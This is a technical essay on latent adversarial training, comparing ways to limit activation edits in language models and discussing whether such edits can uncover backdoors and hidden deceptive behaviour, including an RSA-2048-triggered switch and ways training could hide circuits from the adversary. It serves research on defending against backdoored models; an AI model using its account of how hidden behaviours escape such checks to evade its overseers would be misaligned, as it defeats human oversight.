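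This complicates any search for hidden behaviours that fixes the length of the edit and varies only its direction. If the length is too small, every edit stays on the plateau and the search finds nothing, but if it is too large, many edits produce repetition or gibberish. Plateaus also end at different distances in different directions, so the same length could be too small to trigger a hidden behaviour in one direction and large enough to make the text incoherent in another.

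## Ways to write the limit

A limit on edits needs a maximum size and a way to measure size, and the same maximum can permit very different edits under different measures. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a latent edit or to choose that size in a principled way.

### Projected gradient descent

LAT adversaries usually search for their edits by projected gradient descent (PGD). For one training example, with the model's weights held fixed, the procedure is:

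1. Start with an edit δ that is zero or small and random.
2. Run the model with δ added to the chosen activations and compute the loss.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. It gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the edit.
4. Take a step of size η that raises the loss. The usual step is δ ← δ + η · g/‖g‖₂ for an L2 limit and δ ← δ + η · sign(g) for a cap on each entry.
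5. If δ now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest edit that doesn't. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, then update the model's weights with the edit in place.

A targeted adversary computes the loss on the harmful answer and steps against its gradient to lower it. The loop in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, written for attacks on images, also computes the gradient, takes a step and then projects, in the same order. It can return the best version found instead of the last one.

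For an L2 limit of ε, the projection shortens the whole edit:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

For a cap of ε on each entry, it treats the entries separately:

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

An L2 limit of 2.5 halves the earlier example edit of 3 and −4 to 1.5 and −2. A cap of 2.5 on each entry turns the original edit into 2.5 and −2.5, which also changes its direction. For an L1 budget of 5, the nearest permitted edit is 2 and −3, because the projection subtracts the same amount from each absolute value. If the adversary may change only one entry, the projection keeps the −4 and sets the 3 to 0.

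The step size and the number of steps can act as a second limit. If the edit starts at zero and the attack takes ten steps of length 0.1, the edit can't get longer than 1, even if ε is 6.

### Four measures on 4,096 entries

The table applies some possible limits to one token's vector in Llama-2-7B. The last column gives the size of the original vector's contribution after RMSNorm, relative to its size without the edit. It assumes that every original entry has magnitude 0.2, so the vector has length 12.8, and that the edit is at right angles to the original vector and as long as the limit allows.

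| Limit | Largest possible entry | Size if spread over all entries | Greatest L2 length | Original contribution after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 on each entry | 5 | 5 | 320 | 4% |
| Cap of 5, at most 10% of entries | 5 | not allowed | 101 | 13% |
| L2 limit of 6 | 6 | 0.094 | 6 | 91% |
| L1 budget of 100 | 100 | 0.024 | 100 | 13% |
| At most 10% of entries, any size | unlimited | not allowed | unlimited | 0% |

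A cap on the size of each entry rules out the single extreme value that worried Jermyn, but it still lets the adversary overwhelm the vector with many moderate values. A limit on the number of entries the adversary can change prevents this but allows a few extreme values. Jermyn proposed using both limits together, but for this vector even the combination permits an edit eight times as long as the vector itself.

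An L1 limit favours concentrating an edit in one entry over spreading it across many. For small edits, the rise in loss is roughly the sum of each entry's change times its gradient, so the most damaging edit under an L1 limit changes only the entry with the largest gradient. Under an L2 limit, the most damaging edit is proportional to the gradient, so it usually spreads over many entries. Under a cap on each entry's change, every entry changes by +ε or −ε. A commenter on Jermyn's proposal suggested an L1 limit, with L2 as a variant, but L2 is the better choice if the aim is to prevent one extreme value from breaking the output.

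An L2 limit restricts both kinds of edit because RMSNorm's divisor is proportional to the vector's L2 length. If the original vector has length r, the edited one can't be longer than r + ε, so with r = 12.8 and ε = 6 the divisor grows by at most 47%. The limit also applies to the change, not the resulting value, so an adversary with an L2 limit of 6 couldn't set a massive activation of 2,622 to zero either.

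If ε is smaller than r, the edit can turn the vector by at most

arcsin(ε/r)

which is about 28 degrees in this case. Once ε exceeds r, the adversary can cancel the original vector completely and put a short one in any direction in its place. RMSNorm then stretches the short vector to normal length, and the next block receives whatever the adversary chose. The length of the vector is therefore a natural upper bound for an L2 limit on a single token, and a useful limit may have to be much smaller.

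*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), an early study of latent training on images, lists L0, L2 and L-infinity as the general options. Fu and Barez (2025) report in *Same Question, Different Words* that LAT for language models usually uses L2.

### One token or the whole prompt

The calculations above treat a single token, but an edit to a prompt of 20 tokens has 20 vectors, one per token. An L2 limit of 6 can apply to each vector separately or to all 81,920 numbers together. If it applies to each vector, the whole edit can have a length of 6 · √20, or about 27. If it applies to the whole prompt, an edit spread evenly has a length of only about 1.3 at each token, or 0.42 in a prompt of 200 tokens. The adversary could instead put the entire 6 on one token, such as the last one in the prompt, where a single spike does the most harm.

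Sheshadri and colleagues write their limit as ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, with one δᵢ for each training example. Read literally, this is a single limit for the whole prompt, but the same notation can also mean a limit on each token's vector. The only way to tell which one a project uses is to check its projection code. Someone who copied a published ε without checking could be off by a factor of √20 on a 20-token prompt.

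*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by stating a limit for each token. Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) against edits to its token embeddings to test whether adversarial training makes a model's internal circuits easier to recover. The adversary starts at a random point, takes ten steps and projects each token's edit separately after every step.

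### Clipping to the batch's range

Pixels in image models have comparable ranges, so a single limit can reasonably apply to all of them. Activations differ much more from one entry to the next, so several methods set the limit according to the values the model normally produces.

Casper and colleagues limit the size of edits and also clip the edited activations to the range of the batch's unedited activations. Each original value lies inside that range, so clipping never makes an edit larger, and the size limit still holds.

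How much clipping helps probably depends on the model. In the ResNet-50 image classifier, the edited activations come out of a function that sets negative values to zero, so the smallest value is 0. Clipping therefore keeps the adversary from creating negative values, which the rest of the network never normally receives.

In a language model, massive activations make the clipping range very wide, as they do when clipping guards against hardware faults. Casper and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B-chat after layer 4, where the base model's spikes have already appeared, so almost any batch of text would contain one. If the chat model's spikes are similar, the range runs from about −1,500 to 2,600, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 could rise to 2,600 without being clipped. Only the size limit would prevent such an extreme edit. This is an inference from the measured spikes, since the study doesn't report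 the clipping ranges.

### Scaling by standard deviation

Casper and colleagues also tried giving each activation an allowance in proportion to how much it varies. The adversary chooses an edit δ within the usual limit, and the software multiplies each entry by σᵢ, that activation's standard deviation in the batch, before adding it. A setting of 1 changes an activation with a standard deviation of 0.3 by 0.3, and one with a standard deviation of 3 by 3. A small minimum α keeps activations that barely vary within the adversary's reach. (The printed formula takes the larger of δᵢσᵢ and α, which would turn every negative change into a positive one. The minimum presumably applies to σᵢ.)

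They compared this with the plain limit in image classification, text classification and text generation and found no clear difference, so they pooled the two kinds of run in their main results. The comparison was fairly coarse. Each condition included runs with several values of ε, and they plotted performance on ordinary data against robustness for all of them. The scatter could easily have hidden a modest advantage for one method.

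Massive activations could also cause problems when edits are scaled by each entry's standard deviation, σ. Suppose an entry is close to 0 at 99 tokens and 2,557 at one. Its σ over the 100 tokens is about 254. If the software calculates σ over all tokens, a setting of 1 for this entry adds 254 at any token the adversary chooses, including those where the entry is normally near zero. The scaling, which is meant to keep edits realistic, would then allow the kind of spike that the limit is supposed to prevent.

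### Whitening

Scaling by standard deviation treats every entry separately, although activations often vary together. Whitening takes this into account. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary, and rescales them so that the standard deviation is 1 in each. The adversary works in these new coordinates, and the software converts the edit back before adding it:

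δ = V S u, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε

Here the columns of V are the principal directions, S is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations along them, and u is the edit in whitened coordinates. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, an ε of 1 allows an edit of length 10 along the first but only 0.1 along the second.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this when training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget Harry Potter. Their basic method trains the model away from the original text and towards a version in which generic content replaces the Harry Potter details. LAT adds an adversary that tries to bring the original text back. They computed the principal components from activations on both versions, hoping the edits would change whether the model recognises the text as Harry Potter but keep the rest of the text's meaning.

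The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and how much Harry Potter knowledge GPT-4 found in the model's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides asking in Spanish, the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back with a jailbreak prompt, a summary of the books and an excerpt from the first one.

| Training | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
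| Original model | 0.467 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Basic method | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Basic method with LAT, plain L2 limit | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Basic method with adapter | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Basic method with adapter and LAT, whitened limit | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the whitened version forgets less but preserves general capability better. It clearly forgets less, since it scores higher on all four tests of Harry Potter knowledge. Its advantage in general capability appears only relative to training without an adversary. Plain LAT lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and whitened LAT raised it by 0.8, but the two final models have practically the same score.

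The experiment also can't isolate the effect of whitening, because for the whitened runs the researchers trained the model through a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. The basic method has no adversary, so whitening cannot affect it. Yet in the runs with the adapter, its MMLU score was 2.4 points lower and the excerpt brought back more knowledge. The adapter most likely caused those differences. A clean test would use the same adapter with both limits.

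There is also reason to doubt that whitening makes edits gentler, because it allows the largest edits in the directions where activations normally vary most. In Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments, turning activations in such directions raised perplexity about twice as much as turning them in random directions. An edit can therefore leave the model in a statistically ordinary state and still change much of what it was computing.

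### A share of the activation's length

A simpler way to fit the limit to the model is to set it as a percentage of the activation's length. Casper and colleagues set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' length in each batch so that they could compare layers of a text classifier called DeBERTa. They got the best results at layer 3 of 24. Elimadi used limits of 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the average length of the token embeddings in the batch.

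A limit set as a percentage of the edited vector's length also limits how far the adversary can turn that vector. At 10%, the adversary can turn it by at most 5.7 degrees, and at 50% by at most 30 degrees. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation by about 30 degrees towards a steering vector, perplexity rose roughly eightfold on average. A 50% limit would therefore be loose for an adversary that edits every token.

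An average over tokens is less reliable, because the first token's vector can be much longer than the others. If 99 tokens in Llama-2-7B have vectors of length 12.8 and one has a vector of length 2,622, the average is 39. A limit of 10% of that average is 3.9, which is 30% of an ordinary vector's length. The adversary could then turn an ordinary vector by about 18 degrees, compared with 5.7 degrees if the limit were 10% of the vector's own length. Elimadi leaves special tokens, such as the one that separates documents, out of the average, and his adversary never edits them. In a middle layer, a developer would also have to leave out any ordinary word or full stop that has a spike.

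### A separate limit for each layer

Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results when the adversary edited several layers, each with its own limit. They settled on four evenly spaced layers, for example layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments, and chose the size of the limits by trying several values.

Separate limits on each layer's edit don't bound the total. Edits add up in the residual stream, so four edits of length ε can total 4ε if they point in the same direction, or 2ε if they are at right angles to one another. The layers in between can also amplify an early edit. Editing four layers instead of one with the same ε therefore makes the adversary considerably stronger.

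The same ε can also be harmless in one layer and far too large in another. Sheshadri and colleagues ran into this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to produce a meaningless, randomly chosen activation at one layer in response to dangerous text. When the adversary edited activations two layers before that layer, the researchers had to use a smaller ε or the model failed to unlearn the material. They got the best results with edits one layer before it.

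This seems to conflict with the finding that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow the edit, which suggests that early edits need to be larger. But vectors are often shorter in earlier layers, so the same ε is a larger share of their length. RMU also computes its loss on activations only a layer or two after the edit, so few layers can correct the edit before the loss is computed.

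The commenter on Jermyn's proposal suggested, for a different reason, that edits to later layers should use up more of a shared budget. This is a softer version of Jermyn's ban on editing the last few layers. In models whose residual stream grows from layer to layer, a fixed ε already has some of this effect, because an edit of the same size changes the stream's direction less in later layers.

### Caps calculated from the weights

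Jermyn replied that he would like to base the cap on the Agent's weights. If the inputs and weights are all around 1 in size, then in the worst case every one of them is +1 and each layer multiplies the activations by the number of neurons in it. For L layers with N neurons each, this gives a cap of

N^L

For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the cap is 2³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. The largest number that float32 can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the cap would never take effect. After only three layers, the cap already exceeds 10⁹.

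Jermyn also mentioned a tighter version, which multiplies together the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weight matrix. Strictly, the calculation needs the largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can lengthen any vector. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero can still lengthen a vector tenfold. This version gives a far smaller cap, but the cap still compounds with each layer. If every layer has a largest singular value of 2, the cap for 32 layers is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which would still permit Jermyn's example of an edit that is too large. If the value is 1.5, the cap is about 430,000.

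Both calculations describe a plain stack of layers. In a pre-norm transformer, RMSNorm fixes the length of each block's input before the learned scales are applied, so the residual stream grows by addition instead of multiplication. A cap that takes this into account would be much lower, but still too loose to be the only limit. Any cap derived from the largest activation the weights could produce must allow the activations they do produce, and Llama-2-7B produces values of 2,622, which would dominate the vector of an ordinary token. Jermyn proposed the cap only as something the Surgeon should certainly not exceed, and it is sound for that purpose.

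### Penalties in place of a hard limit

Jermyn's other suggestion was to charge the Surgeon for the size of its edits. He described a loss of the form "size of edits + loss of agent", which the Surgeon would minimise. Taken literally, this would have the Surgeon help the Agent, so the Agent's loss presumably enters with a minus sign. The Surgeon then maximises

L(h + δ) − λ · size(δ)

where λ is the price of each unit of size. The measure of size could combine several concerns, and Jermyn names the largest single edit and whether the Surgeon edits an entire layer.

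Suppose one edit of length 3 makes the model misbehave, with an average loss of 2 per token, while another of length 640 turns the output into garbage, with a loss of 11. If the penalty is λ times the edit's length, the Surgeon prefers the shorter edit when λ is between about 0.014 and 0.67. Above 0.67, it prefers no edit at all. It would never choose an edit of length 10⁹ at these values of λ, because the loss levels off as edits grow but the penalty keeps rising.

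Any hard limit between 3 and 640 would give the same result in this example. Unlike a hard limit, the penalty lets the Surgeon make an unusually long edit when the gain is large enough. The penalty still requires choosing a number, λ, which is hardly easier to interpret than ε.

Fu and Barez turn the problem around by limiting the effect of the edit instead of its size. They want a model to answer equally well however a user words a question, and they use edits to its hidden states as stand-ins for rewordings. Their adversary solves

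maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

where J(δ) is the loss on the correct answer with the edit and J(0) the loss without it. PGD can't enforce this constraint, since there is no simple way to project onto it. The method instead alternates between two updates. One changes the edit to make it longer while keeping down a penalty for breaking the constraint, and the other raises the weight of this penalty if the loss has moved too far and lowers it if there is room to spare.

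This rule excludes edits that turn the output into garbage, however small the edit. It would also block an ordinary LAT adversary, which is meant to raise the loss. A developer could avoid this problem by limiting the rise in loss on harmless requests while the adversary attacks the refusals, though Fu and Barez did not test that.

An adversary that maximises the length of its edits could also produce very long ones that barely affect the model. For example, adding a vector to itself doubles its length, but RMSNorm gives the next block the same input as before. Lengthening a spike that already dominates its token has almost no effect either.

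Fu and Barez chose length because it is related to how badly a model handles rewording. For 100 queries, each with ten rewordings, they measured how far the worst rewording lay from the original in the hidden states of Llama-2-13B-chat. The rank correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was 0.36, so distance predicts only part of the harm. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out more generally that two texts can mean the same thing without being close in L1 or L2 distance. They trained a detector for malicious instructions either on limited changes to text embeddings or on paraphrases written by a language model, and the paraphrases tended to work somewhat better.

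### Escape by enlarging the activations

If ε is fixed, training can make the same edit matter less by making the model's activations larger. This weakness exists whichever measure the limit uses.

Rescaling the weights of a Llama-style model can weaken edits of a fixed length. Multiplying the embedding matrix and the output matrices of all the attention and MLP blocks by 10 makes every vector in the residual stream ten times as long. RMSNorm divides this factor out before each block and before the final logits, so without an adversary the output stays the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant under the root. But an edit of length 6 can now turn a vector by at most 2.7 degrees, down from 28, because the vector's length has grown from 12.8 to 128.

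The loss under attack would fall without making the model safer, because a jailbreak is text and passes through the same enlarged weights as any other input. Training on harmless text wouldn't prevent this. In some experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues penalise the model for departing from its original predictions on such text, but a rescaled model makes the same predictions and so incurs no penalty. Jermyn's warning sign, an adversary that always wins, wouldn't appear either.

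This follows from the formulas, but they don't show whether it happens in real training runs. A tenfold increase would require large changes to many weights, which a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to make. Smaller increases also help against the adversary, though, so the gradient can point towards them from the start. A developer can check by recording the average length of the activations during training. If it rises while the loss under attack falls, some of the apparent robustness may come from larger activations.

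Limits that follow the model's current activations remove most of this incentive. Elimadi's limit grows with the embeddings because he recalculates it for each batch. Limits based on scaling by standard deviation also grow, as do those based on whitening if the software keeps updating the components. A percentage that the developer converts into a fixed number before training does not. Even an up-to-date average leaves some incentive, since a model could lengthen the vectors that the adversary attacks most successfully and shorten others. A limit set as a share of each token's own length removes it, because the maximum angle by which an edit can turn the vector then stays the same whatever the vector's length.

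## Whether a limit hides the behaviour being looked for

A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* liked Jermyn's proposal but saw a problem with limiting the size of the change to each activation. The model that misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 might record whether they are present in a single activation, which is very large if they are and very small otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes couldn't directly raise that activation from very small to very large. It would have to find small changes to the many earlier activations that affect it, which the commenter thought might be as hard as factoring the number.

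### Reaching a switch through its inputs

Suppose the switch's value is the sum of n earlier activations, each with weight 1, and the value must shift by 100 to flip the switch.

| Limit | Largest shift by editing the switch itself | Largest shift by editing its inputs | Inputs needed for a shift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 on each activation | 5 | 5n | 20 |
| L2 limit of 6 | 6 | 6√n | 278 |
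| L1 budget of 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

With enough inputs, small changes add up and the cap doesn't hide the behaviour. But a neuron with thousands of inputs usually has weights much smaller than the 1 assumed here. If input i has weight wᵢ, the largest shift is ε · Σ|wᵢ| for a cap of ε on each input, ε · √(Σwᵢ²) for an L2 limit of ε, and ε · max|wᵢ| for an L1 budget of ε. If every weight is 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, flipping the switch under the cap of 5 takes 400 inputs instead of 20. The largest shift under the L2 limit of 6 is then 6 however many inputs there are, which is too small to flip the switch.

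When the switch depends on a sum, an adversary can also avoid the hard part of the RSA example, which is finding the factors. Suppose the model multiplies two numbers from the prompt and compares the product with RSA-2048 bit by bit. It has 2,048 activations that are 1 for a matching bit and 0 otherwise, and the switch turns on only if they add up to 2,048. A wrong pair of numbers would match about half the bits by chance. The adversary can make up the difference by adding 0.5 to each activation, which a cap of 5 allows. It doesn't need the factors because it edits the result of the comparison. The same edit has an L2 length of about 23, so an L2 limit of 6 would forbid it.

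If the adversary can edit only activations before the multiplication, it has to supply two numbers with the right product, which means factoring RSA-2048. The commenter's worry is therefore most serious when the adversary can edit only early layers, or when the model does the whole check between two layers the adversary can edit.

Edits within a size limit can activate some real backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that targeted LAT removed backdoors without any knowledge of the trigger. However, researchers had planted these backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning, which does not require a backdoor to respond only to an enormous shift in activations.

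### What a budget gives up

The commenter instead suggested a "modification budget" that the Surgeon could divide among a few large changes or many small ones. This is the L1 limit from the table, and 100 units are enough to flip the switch directly.

Jermyn accepted the objection. The cap he proposed in reply allows any value the Agent's weights could produce, so it can't prevent an edit from flipping a switch that the model can flip itself. In the toy example, it takes at least 100 inputs of about 1 to bring the switch to 100, and with that many inputs the cap is also at least 100. Jermyn also liked the budget, and his penalty on the size of edits was his version of it.

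The drawback of an L1 budget is that it again permits one large edit anywhere. If the adversary can add 100 to the switch, it can also add 100 to any of the other 4,095 entries in a Llama-2-7B vector. By the RMSNorm calculation, this would shrink the contribution of ordinary entries to roughly an eighth of its original size. An untargeted adversary may well use its budget to garble the text. A targeted adversary would favour the switch, but someone must first choose the harmful answer to aim for, which is difficult if nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is.

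Limits scaled to each activation's normal variation make the problem worse. The switch never turns on during ordinary training, so its standard deviation there is tiny. If that standard deviation is 0.2, a shift of 100 is 500 standard deviations. Scaling edits by standard deviation would therefore give the switch one of the smallest allowances in the layer, and whitening would do the same to a direction that only the trigger activates. Both methods are meant to keep edits realistic, but they are calibrated on data in which the bad behaviour never occurs.

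### Behaviour that appears suddenly

Another commenter, Oam, pointed out that Jermyn's plan assumes that deception develops fairly continuously. A model would have to be slightly deceptive before it became very deceptive and hid its internal states, and small edits would still reveal the deception at that early stage. Oam wondered whether more capable models might skip that stage. Jermyn agreed that this was an assumption and thought that whether it held depended on the training. He expected sudden deception to arise more easily in a model assembled from pre-trained pieces than in one trained from scratch.

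The commenter with the RSA example saw a close connection to a different kind of continuity, which is whether bad behaviour changes smoothly with the activations. The usual building blocks of a transformer compute continuous functions. But a continuous function can be almost flat for a long way and then rise steeply, and on the flat part, gradients give an adversary little information about which way to move.

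Suppose a model gives either a harmful or a harmless answer, and the switch has the value x. Let the probability of the harmful answer be

p = 1 / (1 + exp(50 − x))

The probability of the harmful answer is about 2 × 10⁻²² at x = 0 and almost 1 at x = 100. An edit of 5 raises it from 2 × 10⁻²² to only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so in practice the model still never gives the harmful answer.

An untargeted adversary tries to increase the loss on the harmless answer, −ln(1 − p). The slope of this loss with respect to x is p, which is about 2 × 10⁻²² at x = 0, so almost any other activation will look more promising to the adversary. A targeted adversary tries to reduce the loss on the harmful answer, −ln p. At x = 0 the slope of that loss, −(1 − p), is almost exactly −1 even though the switch is far from flipping, so the targeted adversary would find the switch and push it as far as the cap allows.

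That alone doesn't fix the model. With the edit, the loss on the harmless answer is only 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so training the model to give that answer would barely change it. A developer would learn more by checking the adversary's own loss, which falls from 50 to 45, and then testing a larger edit in the same direction.

If the model instead uses max(0, x − 50), which is exactly zero below the threshold, both slopes are zero at x = 0 and neither adversary gets any signal from the switch. The plateaus that researchers have found around real activations may be a milder case of this, since the output barely changes until an edit reaches a certain size.

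Oam suggested training the Surgeon in step with the model, or giving a Surgeon with a fixed algorithm more time to run as the model improves. Jermyn thought this was a good idea. More computation can help the Surgeon search among the permitted edits, but it can't help if the limit excludes every edit that flips the switch. Jermyn also suggested loosening the constraints as the Agent improves, which addresses that problem more directly.

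### Training that favours hard-to-edit internals

A user called Jozdien asked why LAT wouldn't push a model towards more "encrypted" internals, even if the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Making the internals harder to edit is one way to resist the Surgeon.

Another user, scasper, thought that this would not happen in general. A model could only cause it deliberately if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That would be a form of gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it, and scasper considered this a significant challenge for the model. Most formal descriptions of learning treat a model's internals as the machinery that runs the algorithm, not something the algorithm reasons about.

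This answers a worry about deliberate hiding, but Jozdien had asked about the pressure from training itself, which requires no intent from the model. Suppose a switch flips at a value of 3 and the Surgeon can add 5. Gradient descent could remove the bad behaviour behind the switch, or it could raise the threshold to 10 and make the real trigger produce a signal of 20. The Surgeon fails either way, and if the training data never contain the trigger, the loss on the edited examples is the same. But a model with the higher threshold would still misbehave when the trigger arrived. A model could similarly escape a fixed limit by enlarging all its activations, but here only one circuit has to change.

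Jermyn conceded that LAT pushes towards internals that are harder to attack. He hoped training would reach real robustness more easily than encryption, because a model that can recognise a rogue thought as something not to act on would look robust. A commenter replied that "encrypted" might only need to mean slightly too difficult for the Surgeon. Training could then move the model away from easily found deceptive circuits instead of away from deception, especially with a weak Surgeon. Jermyn agreed that this could definitely happen.

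He thought one could always make the Surgeon stronger, and that the difficulty was keeping it from becoming trivially powerful. His main question was whether a Surgeon could be powerful enough while a well-behaved model could still defeat it. The reply was that a Surgeon of limited size, which Jermyn wanted for safety reasons, might not be able to become arbitrarily powerful.

*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* compared LAT with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with adversarial training on the embeddings, and found that LAT appeared to encode refusal in a more distributed way. An edit along one direction may then remove less of the refusal, which is what developers want. If LAT also made harmful behaviour more distributed, which this result doesn't show, a limited adversary would have more trouble switching it on.

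### How much a few edited activations can dictate

All these objections suppose that a limited adversary may be too weak, but it may also be too strong. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate by editing the vectors of a few tokens. He chose random token sequences for the prompt and the target, then edited the vectors of the first few prompt tokens right after the embedding layer. An edit succeeded if it made each target token, in turn, the model's most likely next token.

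The length of the target that an edit could dictate half the time grew in proportion to the number of edited tokens:

| Model | Entries in each token's vector | Output tokens dictated per edited token | Entries needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

The edit could control text far away from it. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 unedited tokens between the two made no visible difference. With about 2,000 tokens in between, an edit to the first token could still determine about eight tokens at the end. An optimised edit to an early token can control the reply, even though an arbitrary spike there may hardly affect it.

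These results are strong evidence against relying on Jermyn's 10% rule alone. Fort also let the attacker edit only a random fraction of each vector's entries, and the number of output tokens the attacker could dictate fell in proportion. At the rate for Pythia-1.4B, changing 10% of the entries at each of 20 prompt tokens should let the attacker dictate about 257 tokens, far more than a typical refusal or a short harmful answer.

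Fort's results are weaker evidence about a limit on size, because his edits were small only in the number of activations they changed. He set no maximum size and named size-limited edits as a direction for further research. His optimiser took 300 steps, and at the setting he used, it typically moves an entry by no more than about 0.1 per step. A single entry could therefore have moved by roughly 30, six times Jermyn's example of 5. The results don't show how much of this control would remain under a limit of 5, or of a few percent of the vector's length.

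Small edits can do damage, as the arithmetic tests on Qwen2.5-7B showed, but making a model get a multiplication wrong takes much less control than making it write a specific paragraph.

In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, Zeyu Qin questioned Jermyn's claim that access to the internal state makes the Surgeon's job much easier. Qin thought that changing the state selectively was no easier than searching for a bad input. When Fort compared activation edits with ordinary text attacks in Pythia-70M, he had to replace about 12 prompt tokens to dictate a single output token. His search tried all 50,304 tokens at each position, or about 600,000 candidates. The edits took at most 300 gradient steps and could dictate about 24 output tokens from one prompt token. There are faster ways to search for text, but with no limit on size, editing was clearly easier here. Qin could still be right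 about an adversary with a tight limit, and the RSA switch is a case where he might be.

### States that no input can produce

Fort's targets were random tokens, so an edit that made a model produce 100 of them in the right order did not reveal a tendency to write that text. The text came from the edit, and a targeted adversary in LAT could supply a harmful answer in the same way.

Text can produce only a tiny fraction of the states an adversary can create. In Pythia-70M, each token has a vector of 512 entries, and Fort stored each entry in 16 bits, so there are about 2⁸¹⁹² possible vectors. Right after the embedding layer, text can produce only 50,304 of them, or about 2¹⁶. Later layers mix in information from other tokens, but there are still far fewer prompts than possible sets of vectors. For example, there are about 2³¹² possible 20-token prompts, whereas 20 vectors together have about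 2¹⁶³⁸⁴⁰ possible values. Longer prompts widen the gap, because each extra token adds about 16 bits of choice in the text and 8,192 bits in the vectors.

This count somewhat exaggerates the problem. An edited state can be extremely close to one that text produces, and the model will then usually behave the same way. A size limit keeps the edited state near the unedited one, which text does produce. The behaviour may still be unrealistic, because the adversary searches for nearby states where the model behaves differently.

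A developer also can't dismiss every failure that occurs in a state no input could produce. Suppose the Surgeon flips the RSA switch while the model is reading a question about the weather. The activations now indicate that the prompt contains the factors, although it only asks about rain, so no input would produce exactly this state. The failure still matters because the later layers would respond to the switch in the same way if the prompt did contain the factors.

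Searching for an input that causes the same failure doesn't always settle the matter either. Finding one proves that the failure can happen, but a developer who finds none can't tell whether the edit created the behaviour or the behaviour depends on an input they couldn't have found, such as one containing the unpublished factors of RSA-2048.

One response is to treat resistance to edits as a safety margin, without claiming that each failure could happen in use. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on testing models with attacks on their activations and weights, compares this to construction, where engineers may design a building to withstand five times its maximum expected load. The comparison works best for edits that exaggerate something text can also do, such as making a harmful request seem more harmless than any wording could. It works less well for edits that dictate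 an arbitrary string, because they are a different kind of load rather than a heavier one. Training a model to resist such edits could take effort without making any jailbreak less likely to succeed.

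## Edit sizes used in training and their effects

Casper and colleagues trained with several values of ε in each of their 2024 experiments. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which edits the input, and with a control that added random edits of the same length to the same activations. The control let them check whether any benefit came from the direction of LAT's edits or simply from training under some disturbance.

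Edits of equal length can differ greatly in strength. If the activations have n entries, a random edit of length ε typically moves them by only about ε/√n along any one direction. For a 20-token prompt in Llama-2-7B, a random edit of length 6 moves the activations by about 0.02 along the direction that raises the loss fastest, while an adversary can move them by the full 6 in that direction.

### Latent edits compared with input edits

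In the image experiments, the researchers planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 classifier, then trained it on clean images with one of the three kinds of edit. Four trojans responded to a patch pasted into the picture, and four to an ordinary feature that some pictures already had. The tests included 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so they plotted every saved version of the model by its clean accuracy and its robustness. LAT produced every version on the frontier, which consists of the versions that no other version beat on both measures. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than input edits did for new attacks and for patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for natural-feature trojans. Most versions trained on input edits were more vulnerable to the new attacks than the model was before that training.

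The adversary edited this classifier just before its final pooling and classification step. Jermyn would have barred the Surgeon from editing so late. Under a size limit, the adversary can't always push the output far enough to win, so a tight limit can partly replace that ban.

LAT's advantage was much smaller for text classification. The researchers planted eight mislabelled sentences in the training data, 250 times each, then trained DeBERTa to recognise descriptions of people being injured. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than edits to the input embeddings did for human-written attacks, and by 1.0% more for trojans. It did best where clean performance and robustness were balanced, while some of the models at the ends of the frontier were trained with the other methods.

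For text generation, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight trojans among the desirable ones. Each trojan linked a word such as "alpha" to a nonsensical sentence. They then trained the model on desirable text while editing either its inputs or its activations (LAT), and measured how well it forgot the trojans and the undesirable text. They ran this experiment on two datasets, Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. LAT removed the trojans more effectively than input edits on Anthropic-HH but less effectively on BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same. Removing trojans on BeaverTails was the only case in which input edits were better overall. LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text on that dataset.

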